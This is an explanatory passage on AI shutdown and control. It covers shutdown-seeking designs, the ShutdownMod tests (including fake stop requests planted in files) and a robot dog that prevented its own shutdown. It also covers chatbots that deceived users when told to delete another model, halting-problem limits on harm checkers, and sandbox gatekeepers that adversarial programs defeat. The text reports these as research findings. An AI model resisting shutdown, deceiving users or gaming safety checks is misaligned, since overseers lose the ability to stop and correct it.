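With two possible lengths, an agent that picks both equally often scores 1, and one that picks the longer game nine times in ten scores about 0.47. A second measure compares the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

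Thorstad objects to how much the neutral agent gives up. In one example, the game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. The neutral agent gives up the second coin about half the time, and would do so even if the longer game offered a thousand coins. Cullen and colleagues know about this problem. How much it matters for a real robot depends on how much of the robot's value comes from keeping itself running, and tests on small grids can't settle that.

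In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson instead defend machines that aim to be shut down. If such a machine escaped human control, it would switch itself off, which would also warn its makers about what it could do. The danger is that the machine might manipulate people into shutting it down (the bottom row of the table above), but Goldstein and Robinson argue that this is not so serious. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the uncertainty Russell proposes with gaps in the machine's preferences like those Thornley wants.

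### What AI models do when told to stop

Makers of current AI models mostly rely on training and instructions, which provide none of these guarantees. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works for software agents. They took recordings of agents doing programming and other computer work, inserted a request to stop, and recorded what a model did next. They tried seven models on 150 tasks, with six versions of the request at ten points in each recording, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from their operator.

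Most models nearly always stopped. Failures to comply ranged from 0.8% to 3.6% across the three sets of tasks, though no model complied every time. In a smaller set of tests, the models had no way to check the request. The researchers also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read, where the right response was to carry on. The results for one set of tasks were:

| Model | Didn't stop, could check | Didn't stop, couldn't check | Obeyed a fake request |
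|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. When models had no way to check this, those that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to be easy for an impostor to stop, although DeepSeek V4 Pro did fairly well at both obeying real requests and resisting impostors. Murphy and Woods's hospital robot likewise has to tell nurses from hackers, and a reliable way to do so seems to help a great deal.

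Doubt about whether a shutdown request is genuine doesn't explain every failure. In the tests based on real programmers' sessions, about 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models gave finishing the task as their reason. Kimi K3, for instance, put off a confirmed shutdown on the grounds that its work was "complete and unsubmitted". The stated reason may not be the real cause. If it is, these cases are small-scale examples of Omohundro's argument, because an unfinished job gave the model a reason to keep running.

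Biyani and colleagues note that a model that persuaded its operator never to ask for a shutdown would get a perfect score on their tests. The tests also used only goals that people had given the models, so they can't show how a model would behave if it had learned a harmful goal in training. A model that obeys an order to stop its own work may still resist shutting down other models. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports a study in which chatbots defied orders and deceived users when asked to delete another model.

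### Tests with robots

General AI models now control robots too. In *Inspect Robots*, Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026) had several models operate a real two-armed robot. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which almost always stopped in the software tests. The study didn't test shutdown, and Grover's experiment with the knife and the toy basket is a reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in text will also behave well when it controls a robot.

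Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a test in which a language model controlling a robot dog was told to patrol a room containing a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". In 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. Telling the model to allow shutdown made resistance less common in simulation but didn't eliminate it.

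Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate, since 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. The test does show that a model controlling a physical machine can resist shutdown without anyone telling it to protect itself. The button worked through software that the model could affect, which a careful maker would avoid. A hard-wired switch would have stopped the dog whatever the model did.

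A robot can also fail to stop by mistake. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) tested whether four small language models would follow written safety rules while directing a humanoid robot. The rules included stopping if the robot's camera failed or a person came within half a metre, and sitting down if its battery fell below 15%. Each model worked through five sessions of 100 commands with its full conversation history, using text and made-up sensor readings. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke no rules, Claude Haiku 4.5 broke them 4 times, GPT-4o-mini 19 times and the locally run Qwen3 8B 156 times. Nearly half of GPT-4o-mini's violations involved moving the robot when its battery was low, typically because the model hadn't rechecked the level.

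These models were older and weaker than those in the ShutdownMod tests, but even perfect obedience wouldn't fix some of the problems. A larger Qwen model broke no rules in simulation, but only because it refused 62% of commands outright. The cloud-based models typically took four to six seconds to respond, but the rule for a failed camera allowed only half a second. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that simple monitors on board the robot should enforce urgent stops, and that language models should handle only decisions that can wait for a turn in the conversation.

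## Can anyone prove in advance that a machine will do no harm?

Tests can reveal that a robot ignores a stop command, but a robot that passes every test might still fail in a situation nobody tried. Makers of computer chips and railway signals sometimes prove mathematically that a design can't fail in certain ways. A maker who could do this for a whole robot would have something close to the guarantee that Boden and colleagues claim for household appliances. Several papers argue that this is mathematically impossible, and most of them rely on a 1936 discovery about computer programs.

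### The halting problem

Some programs finish, or "halt", and others run forever. A program that counts down from ten and stops at zero halts. One that keeps adding 1 to a number, with no instruction to stop, never does. The halting problem is to work out from a program's text and input whether it will halt. Running the program settles the question only if it halts, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day or never.

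Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, and Alonzo Church reached the same result independently. A short version of the proof runs:

1. Suppose a program called Checker takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program halts.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, that reads the text of a program and uses Checker to find out whether that program would halt with its own text as input.
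3. If Checker answers "halts", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If Checker answers "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now give Contrary its own text. If Checker answers that Contrary halts, Contrary loops. If Checker answers that it runs forever, it halts. Checker is wrong either way, so it can't exist.

Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question undecidable if no single program can answer it correctly for every case. Some cases can still be easy to answer. For example, anyone can see that a program that only counts down to zero will halt.

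### From halting to harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues turned this into a result about safety in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They imagine a perfect harm-checker that takes any machine's program and the state of the world, and always determines correctly whether running the program would harm people. A second program could then block the harmful programs and allow all others.

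To show that nobody can build the harm-checker, they take any program T and any input I, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on I.
2. Harm humans.

The first step can't hurt anyone, because T has no connection to the outside world. The new program reaches the second step only if T halts, so it is harmful exactly when T halts. A perfect harm-checker would therefore reveal whether T halts. Since this works for any program T and any input I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

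This proof doesn't depend on the machine being intelligent. To apply it to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that such a machine could run any program and that its input could be as complicated as the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain the machine in every case, and that people can at best hope for a small error rate above zero. But their definition of containment also requires the control program to allow everything harmless, so the proof doesn't cover a program that blocks whatever it isn't sure about. Such a program would keep people safe, though it might block a lot of useful work.

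In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that the halting problem's difficulty extends to any property of what programs do, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. In their second result, Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to "display superintelligence", and conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. This is less alarming than it sounds, because Rice's theorem also rules out a universal test for whether a program plays good chess, and people find that out by playing against it. However, trying a machine out can't show that it lacks an ability it hasn't yet displayed, and a maker would want to know that when deciding how many precautions to take.

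### What watching can confirm

Many AI agents work by writing and running small programs. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper that must read each program, decide whether it may run, and back the decision with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. Weld and Etzioni had asked how to make an agent obey a version of Asimov's first law, and Pérez-Acle asks whether any rulebook could certify that it does.

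The paper considers three rules separately:

| Rule | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes | No |
| Never let published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

If a program opens the safe, a record of its steps up to that moment proves it, but a thousand steps without opening the safe don't prove that the program never will. Sometimes other evidence can, such as the lack of any instruction for opening the safe. But Pérez-Acle proves that no system of evidence can cover every program that never opens the safe. The proof adapts Alfonseca and colleagues' construction into "run this computation, then open the safe".

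The third rule is even harder to check, because a program that has answered every request so far may ignore the next, and one that hasn't answered yet may just be slow. Asimov's first law includes this kind of duty, since it requires a robot to act when someone is in danger. Pérez-Acle considers that duty the hardest part of the law to certify.

Even a short, simple program can be hard to judge. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes, as 10 is the sum of 3 and 7. When Pérez-Acle was writing, in November 2026, nobody had proved this, and there was no known counterexample below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>. A program could check 4, 6, 8 and so on, and open the safe if it finds an even number that isn't the sum of two primes. That program is harmless if and only if Goldbach was right. Pérez-Acle tested a version of it with a gatekeeper that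 monitors a program for a fixed number of steps, and the gatekeeper permitted it even after a million. The same gatekeeper caught a program built on the false conjecture that every square is below one million, at step 1,001.

A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would let a rulebook certify this program, but every rulebook would still fail to certify other safe programs. For any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a program that searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would find the certificate and open the safe, so the certificate would be wrong. The rulebook therefore can't certify the program, which never opens the safe and so is safe. Someone can add the program to the rulebook as a special case, but the same method then produces another safe program that the longer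 rulebook can't certify.

### Time limits

A time limit makes the question decidable. The gatekeeper can find out whether a program will open the safe within an hour by running it for an hour in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment with a simulated safe.

Pérez-Acle proves that reading a program's code can't always be quicker than running it. If a gatekeeper always reaches its verdict well before the limit, someone can write a program that runs a copy of the gatekeeper on the program's own code. The program then opens the safe if the verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden", so the verdict is wrong either way. A gatekeeper that is never wrong must therefore take about as long as the limit on some programs. Pérez-Acle tried this on eight gatekeepers, with eight different limits. The one that ran the program for the full time was right every time. The other seven, which included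 one that ran the program for half the time and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction, were always wrong about the programs written to defeat them.

Real machines have finite memory, so in principle an algorithm could answer any question about what their programs do. A program with *m* bits of memory can go through at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states before it must repeat itself. But 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> states, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and far too many to check one by one.

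These proofs rely on programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. To see how ordinary programs behave, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million at random, with 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions. Only 1.6% were unsafe, and most of those could be identified quickly. Among unsafe programs of 24 instructions, a gatekeeper that watched for 8 steps missed 30.2%, one that watched for 16 missed 2.9%, and one that watched for 32 missed 0.2%. Across the whole collection, a gatekeeper that watched for 64 steps missed two programs, and one that watched for 128 or more missed none.

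When checking for leaked secrets, however, the gatekeeper wrongly rejected up to 0.37% of compliant programs no matter how long it watched them. These programs published the same endless sequence whatever the secret was, but their speed depended on the secret, so the outputs for two different secrets never matched when the gatekeeper compared them.

Random strings of instructions are a poor model of robot software, and Pérez-Acle doesn't use them to estimate how often real agents fail. But they suggest that the mathematical obstacle matters most when a program is designed to get past the gatekeeper. A careful maker wouldn't deliberately write such a program, but an AI agent that writes its own code and benefits from passing the check might, as the Hugging Face hack suggests.

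Sandboxes also work less well for robots than for office software. A robot's next action depends on what its camera records, so the sandbox needs a simulated room with simulated people in it, and the test results are only as reliable as that simulation.

### Machines that change, and machines that supervise

A machine might also rewrite itself after someone has checked it. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people could in principle check a fixed, finite system by going through every case, though in practice this can be hopeless. Chess, for example, has about 10<sup>44</sup> positions. If the system changes itself, its makers need to know whether it will still be safe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that for some ways of changing, no algorithm can answer this for every starting program. The proof applies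 Rice's theorem to the property "stays safe after the next change". Makers can avoid the problem by limiting which changes the machine may make, but they lose some of the benefits of self-improvement. They can also halt the machine after each change to check it again, which takes time.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that having one AI supervise another can't guarantee safety either. A supervisor that checks a fixed set of situations will miss any change outside them. For example, if it tests a household robot on the same million requests after each update, the robot can change how it handles some other request and still get the same results. To follow everything a general AI might do, a supervisor would have to be able to run any computation. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an adequate supervisor must itself be a general AI, which then needs its own supervisor, and so on without end.

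This last step is weak. Computer scientists call the ability to run any computation Turing-completeness, and nearly every programming language has it. A supervisor can have it without being intelligent. The theorem about chains of supervisors also assumes that each supervisor rewrites itself, but a maker could use one that doesn't. A supervisor doesn't have to predict everything a machine might do, because it can wait for each action and block the forbidden ones. The point about fixed tests is stronger, and applies to any maker who updates a robot and then reruns the old tests. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that no theorem can settle whether a particular system will ever fall into the gap.

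### *The Alignment Trap* and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even when a question is decidable, finding the answer may take too long to be useful. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that as AI becomes more powerful, society will tolerate fewer errors, while checking for them will become exponentially harder.

The main proof starts with a logical formula containing *m* variables, each of which can be true or false. Yao describes a machine that acts safely on every combination of values that makes the formula true, and unsafely on the rest. The machine is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2<sup>*m*</sup> combinations. Deciding whether it is true for all of them is coNP-complete, so a fast method would also solve a very large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With 100 variables, trying every combination at a billion per second would take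 about 40 trillion years.

Yao makes four assumptions:

1. The machine is flexible enough to give any pattern of yes-or-no answers to *m* inputs.
2. Safety means that the machine doesn't cause a catastrophe on any possible input.
3. More errors never mean less risk.
4. As machines become more powerful, the error rate that society will accept falls towards zero.

The second and fourth are the most important, because the hardness proof only covers error rates below 1/2<sup>*m*</sup>. That limit falls below one in a billion at *m* = 30, so the proof doesn't cover a standard of one failure in a billion for machines at least that complex, although Yao writes that this standard is in the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. Makers of these machines could estimate the error rate with random tests, and about three billion tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the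 standard had been met. That is far too many for a physical robot, but may be possible for software in simulation.

Yao responds to this kind of objection by arguing that averages are misleading for advanced AI, because a powerful machine with bad aims will look for the rare cases where its safeguards fail. This concern is reasonable and similar to what Pérez-Acle's simulations suggest, but it assumes that the machine has bad aims, which none of Yao's theorems proves.

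Some of the other theorems have more serious problems. According to one, safe neural networks occupy zero volume among all possible networks, so training would almost never find one. Yao assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its settings, then concludes that a tiny change can always push a safe network below the required margin. But if the margin is above the requirement, continuity means that small enough changes will leave it there. The safe share wasn't zero in Yao's own experiment either, where 186 of 50,000 random policies of a simple kind (0.372%) met the safety threshold.

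In another theorem, Yao argues that a trap hidden in a machine would be as hard to detect as a strong code is to break. But about half of all inputs trigger the trap, so 20 random tests would miss it only about once in a million times. A trap with a single secret trigger would be much harder to find.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a widely used assumption about problems like the one in Yao's main proof. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes it as the claim that solving a logical satisfiability problem, which means finding out whether any combination of values makes a formula true, takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed the next day and refutes it with an algorithm for formulas made of three-variable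 conditions. The exponent in the algorithm's running time grows more slowly than the number of variables, *n*.

None of Yao's proofs relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the paper never mentions it. The main problem is still coNP-complete, and the theorem about the hidden trap uses a separate assumption from cryptography. But Yao also writes that verification "requires exponential time", which doesn't follow from coNP-completeness. The usual way to justify that step was to assume the hypothesis, which is no longer possible.

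The refutation doesn't make robots any easier to check in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every combination unless the formula has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses, which is too many to store in any computer. The refutation also doesn't affect the results based on the halting problem, since they hold however much time the checker has, or Pérez-Acle's result about time limits, since it doesn't assume that any other problem is hard.

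### Proving particular programs safe

Within weeks, researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk answered Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the proof but disputes what it means for safety. No procedure can check every program, but a maker only has to check the one it plans to release, and can design it to be easy to check. The researchers give the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It has no loop and controls no motor, so anyone can prove that it is harmless. They compare this to mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras's theorem still has a proof.

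A program can do something useful and still be simple to check. Suppose that an AI model plans a robot arm's movements and requests a speed, and a small separate program sends the motors:

speed = the smaller of the requested speed and 0.25 metres per second

If the AI model requests a speed at or below the limit of 0.25, the motors receive the request unchanged. If it requests a higher speed, they receive 0.25. These are the only possible cases, so the speed command never exceeds the limit, however complicated the model is. But the proof covers only speed, and an arm moving slowly can still do harm.

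Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They wrote that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check programs, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They argued that a superintelligence that could help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be so restricted. CSER answers that even a machine better than people at every task they routinely face wouldn't need to run arbitrary programs, only those likely to finish and help with the problem. That claim was easier to defend in 2021, when fewer AI agents wrote and ran their own code. Makers can still limit what that code may do, but they can't inspect all of it before release, because the agent writes some of it afterwards.

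The AI models themselves are hard to verify because they have so many possible inputs. A typical neural network will always halt, since it takes a fixed number of steps to produce each output. But even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 dots has 2<sup>10,000</sup> versions, and nobody has a precise description of which ones show a child. CSER also sees a great potential source of risk in the unintended consequences that complex programs can have.

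It can be hard to tell whether even a very small program will halt. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny abstract machines that write as many symbols as possible before they halt. The record holder with five internal states runs for 47,176,870 steps. When they wrote, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case and proved that the record can't be beaten. The general problem is still undecidable, but people solved this part of it by studying individual machines.

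Pérez-Acle reaches a similar conclusion about gatekeepers. A gatekeeper needs only a list it can check that includes every program it must allow and none it must refuse, so it doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Safe programs that aren't on the list don't run. Several existing systems work like this. The eBPF verifier, which checks programs that extend the core of an operating system, accepts only those it can prove safe. With proof-carrying code, whoever supplies a program must also supply a proof that it is safe, which is usually much easier to check than to find.

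The gatekeeper also rejects some harmless programs, and this problem can get worse as programs grow. Pérez-Acle's simplest rule rejected any program that contained the forbidden action, even if the program could never reach it. In one set of small models, the rule accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3% of those with five. Better methods reject fewer harmless programs. When tested on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in one simple language, they certified 98.2% as safe or unsafe and made no mistakes.

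Makers can also write rules that evidence can confirm. A short record can prove that a robot tested its brakes before its first movement, whatever it does later, but no finite record can prove that it will never hit anyone. For rules about what a robot must never do, Pérez-Acle leaves makers a choice between accepting a cautious list and enforcing the rule while the machine runs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

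The most ambitious attempt to bring such proofs to advanced AI is a research programme called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set it out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and their co-authors include Stuart Russell and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Their approach has three parts:

1. A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world outside it.
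2. A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
3. A **verifier** produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification as long as the world model is accurate.

The proof may set an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The halting problem doesn't prevent this approach, since the verifier can reject any system for which it finds no proof.

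Writing the specification is hard for the same reasons that "harm" was hard to define for Asimov's robots. Yao adds that if every group in society can add its own idea of a catastrophe to the list, there may be nothing a machine is allowed to do. But the world model is probably the hardest part for a robot, because mathematics can't establish that it matches reality. Makers have to check it against the world, and they can do this only in the situations they think to examine.

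The factory arm that stops when someone approaches shows how this could go wrong. Its engineers can prove that it will stop in time if it starts reacting when the person is 0.89 metres away, plus a margin. That proof depends on a small world model in which people walk at no more than 1.6 metres per second and the brakes always work equally well. If a child runs in at 3 metres per second, the arm needs 1.45 metres to stop in time, so the child gets hurt even though the proof contains no mistake.

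Engineers could plan for the worst case, such as someone sprinting at 10 metres per second. The arm would then need 4.25 metres of clear space, which would make it useless in most workshops. Engineers could also use sensors to check their assumptions, so that the robot slows down when it detects anyone moving unusually fast. These checks only work for assumptions that the engineers have identified and can measure.

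A fenced-off robot arm needs a fairly simple world model, covering its own motors, the objects it handles and the gate. A robot that brings drinks to patients needs one that covers thirst, medication, wet floors and how many nurses are free at three in the morning, and in Boddington's example even the people who ran the ward didn't have that model.

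## Is lasting control of a machine smarter than people possible at all?

Undecidability doesn't stop makers from choosing a design that is easy to check. But in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that no design for a superintelligence is safe. He concludes that humanity can't "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence".

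Yampolskiy accepts that some machines, such as a program that only plays noughts and crosses, are simple enough for people to check and control completely. He focuses on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks people will eventually have to face it and will get only one chance. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky once observed that people call something impossible either because mathematics rules it out or because they can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy sets himself the demanding task of showing that controlling such a superintelligence is impossible in the first sense.

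### Four ways to stop a car

Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control by how a self-driving car might respond when someone tells it, "Please stop the car!"

1. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway.
2. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
3. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop.
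4. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at the gym because it believes the passenger would benefit from a workout.

A car that obeys orders literally may cause a pile-up, and it would also obey a malicious passenger. Yampolskiy also argues that no machine can follow every order, because a car told to "Disobey!" can't comply without disobeying. That is true, but it has little to do with safety. A human chauffeur couldn't follow that order either, and a car can ignore it and keep driving without hurting anyone.

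On full delegation, Yampolskiy mainly criticises an early proposal of Yudkowsky's, that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. Yampolskiy replies that these improved people would not be us. A machine acting on their wishes would have to either impose those wishes on the people now alive or replace those people. The improved people might even decide that nobody should be born. This is a good reason not to let a machine decide everything by guessing what people might become. But Yampolskiy also claims that people are unsafe as long as their values differ at all from the machine's, which is too strong. Neighbours with different values usually live together safely, and Thorstad's machine that cares slightly too much about green tea would be no threat either.

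Yampolskiy treats implicit and aligned control as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. If the passenger has smelled smoke, an implicitly controlled car looking for the hard shoulder may take too long to stop, and an aligned one heading for the rest stop probably will. An aligned machine may also refuse a direct order because it infers that the person wants something else. Yampolskiy concludes that humanity can be "either protected or respected, but not both".

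When von Wendt and Ellen summarised the paper on the forum LessWrong, a reader complained that it attacks two extremes and then dismisses everything in between. The complaint is fair, because makers mostly work between those extremes. A driverless taxi that pulls over when asked is under something like implicit control. Nobody guarantees that it will always pick a good spot, but its passengers are fairly safe and still have some control. Yampolskiy therefore needs a separate reason to think that such compromises would fail with a far more capable machine.

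### Explaining, predicting and checking

One of his arguments is that nobody can explain all of an advanced AI's decisions both completely accurately and simply enough for people to understand. A human brain has a finite number of possible states, so some minds must be too large for any person to grasp in full. Patients can't follow everything that happens in a surgeon's brain either, so they rely on the surgeon's training and results. That works less well for a machine, because people have long experience of what surgeons tend to want and lack that experience with advanced AI.

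Yampolskiy also offers a proof that no person could always predict a superintelligence's decisions. A person who could would be able to make the same decisions, and so would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof covers only exact predictions of what the machine will do. A weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. Likewise, people can know that a robot arm with a separate speed cap will never get a command above its limit, whatever the AI model outputs. Yampolskiy accepts that people could make statistical predictions about a superintelligence. To keep control, people mainly need to predict a few things, such as whether the machine will stop when told, and the proof doesn't show that these are impossible to predict.

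He similarly argues that verifying a complicated program can give people a lot of confidence but never certainty, partly because the check itself may contain a mistake. He also cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem from control theory that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of what it regulates. He infers that people can't regulate a superintelligence because they can't model it. But the theorem is about the best possible regulator, and the speed cap is useful without any model of the AI that requests the speed.

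Yampolskiy sums up the conflict in a graph where a machine's autonomy rises with its capability while human control falls. He compares capability and control to position and momentum in quantum physics, where knowing one more precisely means knowing the other less precisely. He also quotes Wiener's remark that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The graph is a sketch that isn't based on measurements, and present machines don't always fit it. For example, a car that can find the hard shoulder is more capable than one that can only brake, and also better at doing what its passenger asked. Control might still fall as machines pass human intelligence, but the graph is based on that assumption and isn't evidence for it.

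Yampolskiy allows that people could give up some of an AI system's capability to keep some control over it. He writes that such a system could be "very beneficial and present only a limited degree of risk". He also suggests using many powerful but narrow AI systems instead of a single general one, which would keep people partly in charge.

### Does imperfect control mean danger?

People live with many things they don't fully control, such as horses and national economies. Yampolskiy himself writes that loss of control "doesn't necessarily mean existential risk". He gives the example of babies, who aren't in charge but are much safer with far more capable adults looking after them. A superintelligence could in principle look after people the same way. The comparison is only mildly comforting, because evolution gave parents a strong tendency to care for their children and nothing comparable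 has shaped machines. Babies also outgrow their dependence on their parents, while people might not outgrow theirs on a superintelligence.

So the danger depends on what an uncontrolled machine would do and whether people could recover from its mistakes. Cutting the chance of extinction from 10% to 0.1% would be an enormous achievement, even though some risk would remain. Yampolskiy's claim that there is "no such thing as partial safety" when human survival is at stake therefore can't be right if taken literally. It is also hard to reconcile with the end of the paper, where he says that people can make AI "safer in proportion to our efforts".

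### A perpetual safety machine

His better argument concerns how long control must last. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared lasting control of a superintelligence to "a perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on that podcast. In their paraphrase, Yampolskiy thinks a guarantee would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, while the system keeps changing itself.

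Small risks do build up. If the chance of an irreversible failure is *p* in each year that people have survived so far, the chance of at least one failure within *n* years is:

total risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

At a constant risk of 1% a year, failure becomes more likely than not after 69 years. The result is very different if the risk falls, as in the right-hand column below, where it starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years.

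| Years | Constant 1% a year | Risk halves each decade |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 17.7% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 18.2% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 18.2% |

If the yearly risk keeps halving, the total risk never exceeds about 18.2%. In general, the total approaches certainty only if the yearly risks add up without limit. So even if control could fail in any given year, it won't necessarily fail eventually.

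A falling risk can still be unacceptable. An 18% chance of losing everything is terrible, and more than half of it comes in the first decade. If the yearly risk started at 10% and halved just as quickly, the total would be about 87%. The early years therefore matter most, and a maker can't justify a dangerous start by promising to reduce the risk later.

Both columns are illustrations, since nobody has measured the yearly risk from a superintelligence. Yampolskiy would reject the assumption that the risk falls over time, because he expects machines to become more capable faster than people learn to control them. Optimists expect safety methods to improve at least as quickly. The arithmetic doesn't settle which forecast is right, but it shows that Yampolskiy's argument depends on his forecast as well as on the point that no system is perfect.

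The comparison with perpetual motion has a similar gap. Physicists reject perpetual motion machines because energy is conserved, a law that applies to every design. Nobody knows of an equivalent law about control. A clock can also run for centuries without perpetual motion if someone keeps winding it, and people could similarly keep repairing a safety system. But they would have to notice each fault in time, and a machine trying to escape might hide faults from them.

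Whether the software must be free of bugs also depends on the machine's goals. Airliners can fly safely with minor software bugs because most are harmless and other systems catch many of the rest. A hostile superintelligence would search for a bug that would let it escape, so a single flaw could matter much more. If the machine were not trying to escape, most flaws would be ordinary faults.

### What the missing proof shows

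Yampolskiy complains that researchers assume people can control a superintelligence when nobody has proved it. He argues that anyone who says control is possible has to prove it, ideally by producing a solution. He takes the lack of such a proof as a strong sign that building a superintelligence is dangerous.

The absence of a proof is good evidence against a claim only if a true claim would probably have been proved by now. That is doubtful here, because nobody can describe a superintelligence's design in enough detail to prove much about it, and researchers don't agree on a definition of control. Yampolskiy collects dozens of definitions in his paper. He also quotes AI researcher Paul Christiano, who says that not knowing how to solve the problem now "doesn't provide very strong evidence that the problem is impossible". Christiano argues that researchers usually take up to about ten years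 to solve clean algorithmic problems or prove them impossible, so early failures are weak evidence.

The impossibility results rule out perfect prediction, perfect explanation and certain proof. Yampolskiy infers from them that people cannot keep enough control to be safe, but nobody has proved that step either.

The burden of proof makes more sense as a rule about what people should be allowed to do. Drug companies have to show a medicine is safe enough before they sell it, even though regulators don't assume every new medicine is harmful. Society could likewise demand strong evidence of control before anyone builds a superintelligence. This demand would be reasonable whether or not control is possible, because being wrong could do so much harm.

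### Out of reach with present methods

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both worked on the corrigibility paper, are very pessimistic for a different reason. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone. Developers train AI systems rather than designing them piece by piece, so they can't choose a system's goals exactly or reliably identify them afterwards. People learn from accidents with most technologies, but Yudkowsky and Soares think a serious mistake with a superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from it. They want governments to stop its development worldwide.

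Yudkowsky doesn't say that control is impossible in principle. Yampolskiy quotes him as saying that with 200 years to work on the problem and no penalty for failure, he would "feel very relaxed" about humanity's chances of eventually solving it. In 2008, Yudkowsky warned against declaring safe AI impossible, because that is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, and a single working design would refute it.

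This difference affects what a delay could achieve. On Yudkowsky and Soares's view, researchers could use the extra time to find a method that works. If Yampolskiy is right, extra time can make AI safer but can never produce a controlled superintelligence. New evidence could also weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's claim more than Yampolskiy's, because theirs is about particular methods. Their claim would be weaker if developers could reliably give today's systems the goals they intended, and the systems kept those goals as they became much more capable.

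Even some insiders agree that present methods are unreliable. A researcher who had resigned from Anthropic said that the field has no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). But it doesn't follow that everyone will die. For that to happen, a system must also have goals that lead it to harm people and enough power to overcome all resistance, and no earlier failure can have prompted its makers to change course.

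### The case for partial control

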